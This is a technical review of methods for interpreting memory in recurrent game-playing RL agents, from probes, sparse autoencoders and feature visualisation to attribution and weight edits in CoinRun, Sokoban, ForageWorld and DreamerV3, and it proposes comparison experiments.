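Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions whose values are statistically independent. If A and B are independent on–off features, it can recover both, but not their sign or scale. It fails when features depend on each other, as they often do in games. The coin is always at the end of an ordinary CoinRun level, so ICA would probably merge it with the scenery there. Standard ICA also can't find more directions than there are units.

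Non-negative matrix factorisation worked on the convolutional channels of the memoryless CoinRun agent, but it can't take negative inputs, and the entries of a GRU's hidden state lie between −1 and 1. Adding 1 to every entry removes the negative values, but then an entry at zero looks half active. Listing positive and negative parts separately doubles the number of entries and may split one feature into two. Discarding the negative values could lose a lot, because in the Sokoban agent they mark obstacles and help the network abandon blocked routes.

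A linear probe tests for a feature that the researcher chooses in advance. To look for a memory of a hidden saw, the researcher labels each recorded state by whether a saw is behind the enemy, then trains a classifier to predict that label from a weighted sum of the state's entries. The weights give the direction. A probe can't reveal features the researcher didn't think of, and Sharkey and colleagues warn that it detects correlations rather than causes. In *RolloutFaith* (2026), for example, edits along directions from probes and PCA had no clear effect on DreamerV3, an agent with a recurrent world model, in the game Crafter.

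A sparse autoencoder can find more features than there are units. A common version computes

f = ReLU( W_e·h + b ), ĥ = W_d·f + c

and training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ_i f_i. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the λ term keeps most features at zero for any given state. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains why this should separate features: each quantity is present in only a few states, and one direction can reconstruct it wherever it appears.

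The assumption that features are rarely active suits a feature for a saw on the screen better than one for a memory, which an agent may hold for most of a level. The λ term penalises a feature for every timestep it is active. The autoencoder also encodes one state at a time, so it can't represent a feature that consists of a sequence of states. Feature visualisation should maximise a feature's value before the ReLU, because the gradient of the value after the ReLU is zero whenever the feature is off.

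### The 2021 project's directions

In the 2021 AI Safety Camp summary, the team call the work on directions "ongoing" and say they expect directions to be more meaningful than single units. *Saliency as causality*, also from 2021, reports that the rollouts for directions did look more meaningful.

The draft names PCA as the method in one paragraph but refers to "the directions of the ICs", presumably independent components, in the next. The team could have used both, since researchers often run PCA before ICA to reduce the number of dimensions. But PCA and ICA can give very different directions, as the two-unit example shows. The draft also has only a placeholder where it should name the features found. Later passages mention directions for buzzsaws, boxes and chasms, but don't explain how the team identified them.

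The finding that directions are "more meaningful" is also hard to assess when the people judging the rollouts knew which ones came from directions. Blinded raters could compare rollouts for single units, for the directions found and for random directions. If the rollouts for random directions look just as meaningful, the meaning probably comes from the simulator.

### Sparse features in game-playing agents

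Directions don't always improve on single units. An earlier study of the same Sokoban agent, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), trained sparse autoencoders on the 32 hidden values at each square of a layer. The autoencoders explained more than 90 per cent of the variance, but the interpretable features were already present in single channels. Linear probes that used all the channels scored about the same as single channels. Taufeeque and colleagues also found that changing channels altered the agent's moves more reliably than changing probe directions. For box movements, the success rate was 86.3 per cent with channels and 82.5 per cent with probes. For the agent's own movements, it was 53.2 per cent with channels and 20.7 per cent with probes.

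Results on agents with ordinary layers are more mixed. DuPlessie (2025), in *Characterizing Interpretable Features of Reinforcement Learning Models*, trained sparse autoencoders on 24 small, non-recurrent DQNs that play Ms. Pac-Man. Some features were interpretable, but many were dead (they never activated). The autoencoders for the best agents consistently had 400 to 550 live features, and beyond a certain point, agents with more live features played worse. DuPlessie suggests that this range may be right for the game and the size of the network (512 units), but the relationship was loose, with an R² of 0.33.

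Dead features may also arise because the average activation lies far from zero. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives this explanation for why identical autoencoders had almost no dead features on the language model GPT-2 but 72 per cent on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. A recurrent agent could easily have the same problem, because some entries in its hidden state may stay near 1 or −1 for most of a level. Subtracting the average state before training the autoencoder would be an easy precaution. Training the autoencoder more than once would also be worthwhile, since *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cautions that good functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

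*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* adds a network that predicts the agent's action scores from the sparse features, which should favour features that affect behaviour. The paper also measures a feature's precision, the probability that a concept is present when the feature is active. One could apply the same approach to a GRU's hidden state.

### When the memory moves

All these methods look for a direction that means the same thing at every timestep, but a network can also store a memory in a changing pattern. *Recurrent neural network models for working memory of continuous variables* (2021) describes networks trained to remember the orientations of two lines shown one after the other. When the second line appeared, the memory of the first moved into different directions, which apparently protected it, and individual units changed their preferred orientation.

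Suppose a cue c, either +1 or −1, sets a two-unit state to (c, 0), and the network then rotates the state by 30 degrees at every timestep. After k steps the state is

h = c · ( cos(30°·k), sin(30°·k) )

Anyone who knows k can recover the cue perfectly, but the first unit equals c at the start, 0 after three steps and −c after six. An optimiser that maximises this unit can put the cue +1 twelve steps before the end or the cue −1 six steps before it. The rollouts would show opposite cues for the same target, which would look like mixed selectivity. No other direction would separate the cues without k, because both cues take the network through the same twelve states, six steps apart.

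A researcher can test for this with cross-temporal decoding, which *Beyond the brain-computer interface* describes for brain recordings. The researcher trains a probe on states from one delay after the cue and tests it at all the others. If the code is fixed, the probe works at every delay. In the rotating example, a probe trained at the start would be at chance after three steps and always wrong after six.

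A changing state can still contain a fixed direction. Parthasarathy, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Time-invariant working memory representations in the presence of code-morphing*, studied prefrontal activity whose code changed when a distractor appeared, and found a low-dimensional subspace in which the information about the memory stayed the same over time. PCA might miss such a direction. If the rotating example had a third unit that always held 0.1c, a probe trained on all delays together would find it, but PCA would rank it last because it would account for only about 1 per cent of the variance.

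If no fixed direction works, the target has to change with the delay. From recorded play, one can compute the average state k steps after each of two events, such as a saw or a box disappearing behind an enemy. Let d_k be the difference between the two averages and m_k their midpoint. A suitable target is

J = (1/K) Σ_k d_k · ( h_(s+k) − m_k )

where s is the time of the event and K the number of delays included. In the rotating example, J is 2 for the cue +1 and −2 for the cue −1. The rollout should start from a recorded state just before s, since otherwise the optimiser could use the opposite cue six steps earlier to produce the same states.

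This target requires labelled events. Without labels, a researcher could adapt the procedure that Lappalainen and colleagues used on the fly model. They would use the whole sequence of hidden states from a recorded episode as the target and let the optimiser remove any scenery that isn't needed to reproduce those states.

Hidden states that move in loops do occur in game-playing agents. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, let agents attempt the same maze or game level repeatedly while keeping their hidden state between attempts. The tasks included CoinRun, and some agents used GRUs. Once an agent had adapted, its hidden state settled into a closed loop and returned to it after a disturbance. Similar behaviours had loops of similar shape. For such an agent, one could minimise the distance to a recorded loop Γ:

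J = −Σ_t min_φ ‖ h_t − Γ(φ) ‖²

where φ is the position on the loop, so it doesn't matter where on the loop the agent is. However, repeating one level also repeats the observations, and Li and colleagues think that this rhythm helps to create the loop. An agent that gets a new CoinRun level every time may not have one.

A loop in the hidden state also doesn't necessarily hold a memory. In *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026), one agent's hidden state repeated about every four steps in episodes of roughly 500 and encoded little about the task. It therefore makes sense to train a separate probe for each delay after the event before building a moving target. If none of the probes can recover the event from new recordings, there is no evidence of a memory for the target to follow.

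## Testing what a generated episode says about memory

Suppose a researcher maximises a direction in a CoinRun agent's hidden state, and in the resulting rollout a saw disappears behind an enemy. The direction might store information about hidden saws, but it might instead respond to the enemy or to the jump that the agent made just before. The simulator might also have added the saw regardless of the optimisation. The researcher can form a hypothesis from the rollout but has to test it on something else.

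Few such tests exist for agents, but researchers have tested the optimised images of classifiers, which did worse than many people expected.

### Optimised images and photographs compared

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) measured whether optimised images help people predict what a channel of InceptionV1 responds to. Participants looked at reference images that excite the channel strongly or hardly at all, then picked which of two new photographs they thought would excite it more. The references were either photographs or optimised images made with the 2017 method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert.

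In the main experiment, ten people were right 82 per cent of the time with optimised images and 92 per cent with photographs. They were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. In a second experiment, with 23 people, experts and lay participants did not differ significantly. Choosing channels with especially clear images didn't help much.

This task may favour photographs because the test images are photographs too. Someone who has seen nine dogs on lawns can pick another dog on a lawn without knowing whether the dog or the lawn matters, which is what optimised images are supposed to show.

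In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) therefore tested whether people understood what causes a channel to activate. They took a photograph that excites a channel and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square painted over. The square hid the area that affected the channel most in one copy and the area that affected it least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that still excited the channel more. 323 crowd workers and two of the researchers did the task.

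| Reference images | Choosing between two photographs | Choosing between two covered copies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised | 82% | 67% |
| Photographs | 92% | 66–67% |
| None | close to 50% | 60% |

Even here, optimised images had no significant advantage over photographs. Neither kind helped much, since a simple rule of keeping the main object visible scored 63 per cent without any reference images. The two researchers did only slightly better than the crowd workers, so a lack of effort probably doesn't explain why the images helped so little. However, the square is fairly large and may hide several features at once, which limits how much precise knowledge of a channel can help. Scores also varied widely between units, with participants doing very well on a few and close to chance on many others.

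In September 2023, Fel and colleagues gave 191 new participants a closely related task. They compared two versions of their MACO images with the 2017 images and with no images at all. They did not include photographs, so their study can't show whether the newer images now work better than photographs. The clarity ratings that Zhou and colleagues collected for their diffusion images can't show this either, because an image can look clear without helping anyone predict an activation.

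### Pictures unrelated to normal behaviour

An optimised image can also be clear and completely wrong. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks in which this happens. They started with a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to doughnuts, and trained a classifier E that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image from any stage of feature visualisation. They then combined the three into a new unit A, which works roughly as follows:

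A = ReLU( D − kE ) + ReLU( F − k(1 − E) )

Here k is a large constant. For a photograph, E is 1, the first term is zero and A equals F. During feature visualisation, E is 0, the second term is zero and A equals D. The unit therefore responds to feathers in every photograph, but its optimised image shows a doughnut. When the researchers altered the whole last layer of InceptionV1 in this way, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. With another method, they made the optimised images of all 512 units in a layer of ResNet50 nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

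Few researchers need to worry about deliberate deception, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unaltered InceptionV1. They compared how its layers respond to photographs of a class and to the optimised image for that class. On their scale, 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 means as similar as two of different classes. The optimised images scored around 0 in the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Some difference is expected in the earliest layers, which respond to simple textures, but it is worrying that it persists in the middle of the network.

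The same check would work for a recurrent agent. One collects real moments at which the direction is high, and computes the average correlation r_same between their hidden states. Let r_other be the correlation between these states and states from unrelated moments, and r_gen the correlation between these states and the final state of the generated rollout. The score is

(r_gen − r_other) / (r_same − r_other)

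With correlations of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.3, in that order, the score is only 0.25. One should first remove the maximised direction from all the states, because the optimiser has forced their activation along it to be high. A low score would suggest that the rollout activates the direction in an unusual way, even if each frame looks fine.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a more general limit. If we know only which inputs give a unit its highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are, we can guess the midpoint for every other input and be wrong by at most half the range. For neural networks in general, no other method of guessing guarantees a smaller error. We can't be sure whether a new input's activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum.

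This is a worst-case result, and I think it is easy to overinterpret. Researchers usually look at more than two images, and most units are probably less awkward than the worst possible one. But the argument also applies to real photographs if researchers look only at the most extreme ones. A rollout that ends with a hidden saw doesn't show how the unit responds to a visible saw, or to a hidden saw when the agent is moving slowly. Geirhos and colleagues recommend feature visualisation for exploring a network but not for confirming a claim about it, and advise combining it with other methods.

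### Real clips before a high activation

A clip of real play is the equivalent of a photograph. The agent plays several thousand levels while the program records the direction's value at every timestep. The researcher then watches the frames that precede the highest values. Taking at most one clip from each level prevents a single level from filling the list, because neighbouring timesteps have similar values.

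A memory makes it harder to choose where the clip should end. In the latched unit described earlier, the activation stays near 0.995 for as long as the memory lasts. The highest value may come forty timesteps after the saw disappeared, because of a difference in the fourth decimal place. A clip of the preceding twenty frames would then miss the saw. Ending the clip just after the largest rise in activation should work better. A unit that leaks or builds up gradually needs a longer clip, and one can lengthen it until viewers' predictions stop improving.

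Even well-cut clips can suggest the wrong label if they are all extreme. Suppose a unit computes

u = P + 0.2S

where P is 1 if a platform edge is near and S is 1 if a saw is near. Platform edges are near in half of all frames and saws in a tenth, independently of each other. The highest value is 1.2, so all the top clips contain a saw. But the unit is mainly a platform detector, and nine tenths of the frames in which it exceeds 0.5 contain no saw. The memoryless CoinRun agent's "buzzsaw obstacle or platform" feature seems to be a case of this.

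An optimised rollout has the same problem, since it would include both objects. To avoid this, the researcher should look at clips from the whole range of activations, as Cammarata did with photographs for the curve detectors. The researcher should also look for cases where the label fails. If the direction is supposed to store hidden saws, the researcher can use the game's records to find every time a saw went behind an enemy, and check how often the value stayed low.

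Borowski and colleagues' task is easy to adapt to episodes. One group of people would study real clips, another would study generated rollouts, and both would predict which of two new real clips ends with a higher activation. If the true success rates were 82 and 92 per cent, as with images, the experiment would need about 180 independent answers per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent significance level. If they were 60 and 67 per cent, it would need about 740 per group.

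A game also allows a better version of the covered-photograph task. The researcher can remove the saw or the enemy from the level instead of painting over part of the frame, and participants would predict which removal lowers the activation more. If the agent chooses new actions, removing a saw may change where it goes. Having the agent repeat its recorded actions better isolates the effect of the object, although the later frames still change.

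Real clips may well do better in such a comparison too. Generated rollouts would be most useful when they show situations that are rare in recorded play, or show the cause without something that nearly always accompanies it. To prove useful, they would have to lead to a correct prediction that people with real clips didn't make.

### Which part of the past matters

Clips show what came before an activation, and attribution tries to identify which part of it had an effect. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) made an early attempt to apply this to an agent's memory. Their agents have an LSTM with 256 units. At each timestep, the researchers shrank the LSTM's cell vector by 1 per cent and measured the change in the scores from which the agent computes its action probabilities:

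S = ½ ‖ scores before − scores after ‖²

The pattern in Space Invaders was unclear, but in Pong and Breakout the change was greatest just before the ball met the paddle. The agents might use memory most at that moment, perhaps to judge the ball's velocity. But Greydanus and colleagues point out that the agents might be most sensitive to any disturbance then, and they call the result preliminary. A simple control would be to shrink the encoding of the current frame by 1 per cent as well, and see whether the memory's share of the total effect rises.

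Small disturbances are also a poor way to find a latched memory. Shrinking the latched unit from 0.995 to 0.985 changes its value one step later by only about 0.0003. Switching it from on to off would change it by 1.99, and the change would last. Replacing the state with one from a similar episode in which no saw went behind the enemy would therefore be more informative than shrinking it.

The same paper contains a better test of attribution, although for frames rather than memory. The researchers added a few pixels to each frame that revealed an expert agent's most probable action, and trained agents to predict that action. Other agents got random values in those pixels. Both kinds behaved alike, but their attribution maps were clearly different. The researchers then asked 31 students which of two Breakout agents had the more robust strategy. The share who picked the agent that had no useful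 hints was 35.5 per cent after ordinary videos and 58.1 per cent after videos with attribution maps.

This design would suit generated episodes because the researchers know the right answer in advance. One could train an agent on a version of CoinRun in which a coloured square at the start shows which of two later paths is safe. A rollout optimised for the agent's choice of one path should begin with the square whose colour matches that path. If it doesn't, the method has failed on an easy case. An agent might store the colour in its position instead of its hidden state, as in the maze of Déletang and colleagues, but a rollout with the agent in the loop should still contain the square.

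In the newer version of the POPGym Arcade paper, *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) examine memory in many more agents. They train agents with seven memory architectures, including a standard GRU and a transformer, on ten kinds of game. For each agent, they calculate the recall density, which is each past frame's share of the gradient, over the first, middle and last third of an episode.

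In the fully observable games, the gradient was again spread over the whole episode, this time for every architecture and every game. Wang and colleagues call this "value smearing". It also occurred with the GRU and the transformer, so it isn't limited to the newer recurrent layers they had used before.

Irrelevant history also contaminates the hidden state, which is why one noisy frame could change an agent's chosen action 50 steps later. If an early platform in a generated episode raises the activation, the platform may therefore affect the agent without helping it perform the task. Comparing the agent's reward with and without the supposed memory would test whether the memory is useful.

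It is also worth checking whether a task needs memory before looking for memory in the agent. Wang and colleagues compare an agent's reward in a fully observable game with its reward in a version that hides information. In the figures from the 2025 version of their paper, agents with one type of recurrent layer scored 0.99 in both versions of the easy pole-balancing game. In the easy navigation game, they scored 0.91 with full information but only 0.44 without it, so they either fail to remember enough of the map or fail to use what they remember. A rollout optimised for one of their units could show some of what the memory contains, but it would be a poor way to find out what is missing.

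The 2021 team used attribution inside their simulator. *Saliency as causality* describes computing the gradient of an action with respect to the hidden state, and then measuring how well it lines up with each direction:

contribution of d = d · ∂(action score)/∂h_t

In their example, an agent jumps over a saw at the 20th timestep. They report that the saw's pixels just before the jump and the "buzzsaw" direction both contributed to it. This is more specific than watching the rollout because it connects the object, the direction and the action. Such gradients show only the effect of very small changes, and only in the simulator, though the draft treats them as showing causes. Making a large change to the state is a stronger test.

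### Editing a feature out of the agent

The best test of this kind on CoinRun used the memoryless agent. The researchers edited its weights to remove the saw detector, then had the original and edited agents each play 10,000 levels. Failures caused by saws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 per cent of levels. Failures from all other causes stayed about the same, so the edit had not just made the agent worse at the game in general.

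A similar edit for enemies moving left raised failures caused by these enemies from 0.16 to 4.69 per cent. Failures caused by enemies moving right also rose, from 0.12 to 0.97 per cent. This may be partly because enemies can turn round.

The researchers also measured how much of the agent's ability to detect saws remained after the edit. When they made the saws invisible to the unedited agent, saws caused failures in 32.20 per cent of levels. By this measure, the edit removed about 39 per cent of the ability. Repeating the procedure raised this to around half, but they couldn't remove more without damaging other abilities. The agent must therefore have other ways to detect saws. A picture of the feature, however good, could not have revealed this, because it would show only what the feature responds to.

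Testing a memory requires an edit that leaves perception alone. Let d be the proposed direction for hidden saws, scaled to length 1, and m the average hidden state. While a saw is behind an enemy, one could replace the state with

h_t − ( d · (h_t − m) ) d

which sets the component along d to its average and leaves the rest unchanged. If the direction stores the saw, the agent should collide with it more often when it reappears. The same edit along random directions, with changes of the same size, would show how much any disturbance hurts. It would also help to apply the edit at moments when no saw is hidden, since it should then do little.

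The 2021 team tried a more ambitious intervention, which swaps one feature for another. Whenever the agent's state moved in the direction for saws, they moved it in the direction for boxes instead. One way to write this, with s and b as the two directions, is

p = s · (h_t − h_(t−1)), and if p > 0, h_t ← h_t − p·s + p·b

An agent can land safely on a box but not on a saw. If the labels are right, the altered agent should treat saws as places to land. This is more specific than predicting a general drop in performance, and *Saliency as causality* reports that the agent did jump onto saws "much more often".

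The draft has only a to-do note where the numbers should be. The team planned to give the percentage of samples in which the agent died on a saw and the percentage of episodes in which it jumped onto a box, each with and without the swap. We don't know how many episodes they ran or how large the effect was. They also don't describe a swap with a random direction. An agent with a badly disturbed memory might land on saws more often because it controls its jumps less well, so the increase alone doesn't show that it mistook saws for boxes.

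Their other example is confusing. They report that after they replaced the "chasm with an island" direction with the "plain chasm" direction, the agent fell into chasms much more often, as if it expected to land on an island. That explanation fits the opposite swap, where the "chasm with an island" direction replaces the "plain chasm" one. They may have described the swap backwards, but the draft gives no data to settle this.

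If the missing results were good, the swaps would be the best evidence that the project's directions mean what the team thought. They would be weaker evidence for the generated rollouts, because the draft doesn't state whether the labels came from those rollouts, from attribution or from real play.

### Plans in Sokoban agents

Researchers have already learned a fair amount about recurrent agents through other methods, without optimising any episodes. Some of the most detailed work is on Sokoban. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays with four boxes on an 8 by 8 board. The agent has three recurrent layers, each with 32 channels for every square, and updates them three times before each move.

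The researchers guessed that a planning agent might store two things for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either can also be "never". They trained linear probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 more. A probe that reads a single square's 32 values has only 160 weights, so it has little capacity to compute a plan itself. As a further check, they trained probes on the board instead of the hidden state.

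The probes on the hidden state did far better than those on the board. Letting them read the eight neighbouring squares as well made little difference, so each square's own values hold most of the information about it. When the researchers drew the predictions for all squares as arrows, these usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. They also saw the agent extend the routes forward from boxes and backward from targets, and sometimes drop a route that would not work. Bush and colleagues could steer the agent into forming and carrying out different plans by changing the stored directions.

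This combination of probes, baselines and interventions is much stronger evidence than suggestive pictures. How well steering works may depend on which plans one changes, though, since Taufeeque and colleagues' edits along probe directions worked much better for box movements than for the agent's own movements.

An optimised Sokoban episode could reveal a feature that nobody had thought to probe for. Optimisation might also turn up a board on which the agent plans badly, which would be hard to find by guessing. But a rollout contains only the moves the agent makes, so it can't show a route that the agent considered and rejected before moving, whereas a probe can detect one. Even when the agent does carry out a plan, the events that explain the activation come after it, so the researcher should let the rollout continue past the timestep being maximised.

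### Position in a foraging agent

The agents in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* by Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) need memory more. In ForageWorld, they have to find food and water, sleep and avoid predators. The arena has 96 by 96 squares, but an agent sees only 9 by 11 of them at a time, about 1 per cent. Its memory is a GRU with 512 units.

The researchers used ridge regression, a linear regression that discourages large weights, to estimate the agent's position from its hidden state. They trained it on the first three quarters of each episode and tested it on the last quarter. From the current state, they could predict the agent's position 50 to 100 timesteps in the past or future better than a baseline based on its average movement. The state encoded position relative to the starting point, but a decoder for position relative to the agent's own body did no better than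 chance.

This is good evidence that information about position is present over a long period. But the agents were also trained to output their own position, which explicitly encouraged such a memory. Without this extra objective, decoding accuracy fell to chance and the agents did worse in large arenas, so the result doesn't show that reward alone produces the memory. Being able to predict an agent's future position also doesn't prove that the agent has a plan, since an agent that tends to follow regular paths would be predictable too.

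Simmons-Edler and colleagues also found that the agents preferred to revisit food patches that they had visited recently and where they had seen more cows, and avoided those where they had encountered predators more often. This suggests that the agents remember more than their position, but the evidence is a correlation in behaviour and doesn't identify the units involved.

A generated episode could be quite useful here. One could maximise the agent's tendency to return to a patch and see which earlier events the optimiser adds or removes. If it removes a predator encounter from a hundred steps before, a researcher could test that by removing predators from the real environment. Feature visualisation would add much less for position. Maximising the direction for "east" would presumably produce an episode in which the agent has walked a long way east, which we already know from the decoder.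 It also wouldn't show how accurately the agent encodes its position in the middle of the arena.

### Memory circuits in DreamerV3

Unlike the other agents here, DreamerV3 learns a model of the world. Sobotka (2025), in *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3*, looked for the parts of the network that store and use memories. The method learns a mask that switches off most parameters while trying to preserve performance. In the best case, the agent kept its full performance on a task with only 0.16 per cent of its parameters. Gradient-based edits guided by these small circuits changed the agent's behaviour as intended 90 per cent of the time on average.

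The edits show that the circuits give some control over the agent. By contrast, edits along probe and PCA directions in *RolloutFaith* had no clear effect on DreamerV3 in Crafter. The two studies may have used different tasks and measures of success, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

It is less certain that the original agent relies on only these parameters. Sobotka found that masks could improve agents that had not finished training. This suggests that a mask can itself encode some of what training would have taught, so the search for a circuit may create part of the solution as well as find what is already there. Switching off the circuit while leaving the other parameters on would help show whether the agent needs it.

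Identifying a circuit also does not reveal what information it stores. Optimising an episode to activate the circuit could suggest which events the agent stores. DreamerV3's own world model could serve as a first simulator, though it would share the agent's mistakes. The episode could not show that the circuit is complete, because an optimiser can raise the activity of a few units even if hundreds of others have the same function.

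### The comparison nobody seems to have made

No published study seems to compare generated episodes with real clips, probes or edits on the same recurrent agent. *Saliency as causality* doesn't compare its rollouts with any other method, and the studies of ForageWorld, Sokoban and DreamerV3 answer different questions about different agents. The human studies of InceptionV1 are the closest comparison, but their results may not carry over to episodes. People can take in a photograph at a glance, but they may have more trouble spotting what matters in a hundred frames of real play. Generated episodes might therefore have an advantage over real clips that optimised images didn't have over photographs.

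A small experiment could test this. The researcher would choose 20 directions in the hidden state of one recurrent CoinRun agent before generating any rollouts. One group of people would label each direction after watching real clips, a second after watching generated rollouts for the same length of time, and a third after watching both. The researcher would then test whether each label predicts the direction's activation in new levels and the effect of removing the named object. For the labels that do well, the researcher would edit the direction and count the resulting failures, as in the saw experiment.

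The groups should get equal computing time as well as equal viewing time, because training a simulator takes a lot of computing time that could instead be used to record many real levels. It would be sensible to include a few directions with known meanings, such as one for a cue the researcher has added to the game, and a few random ones as a control.
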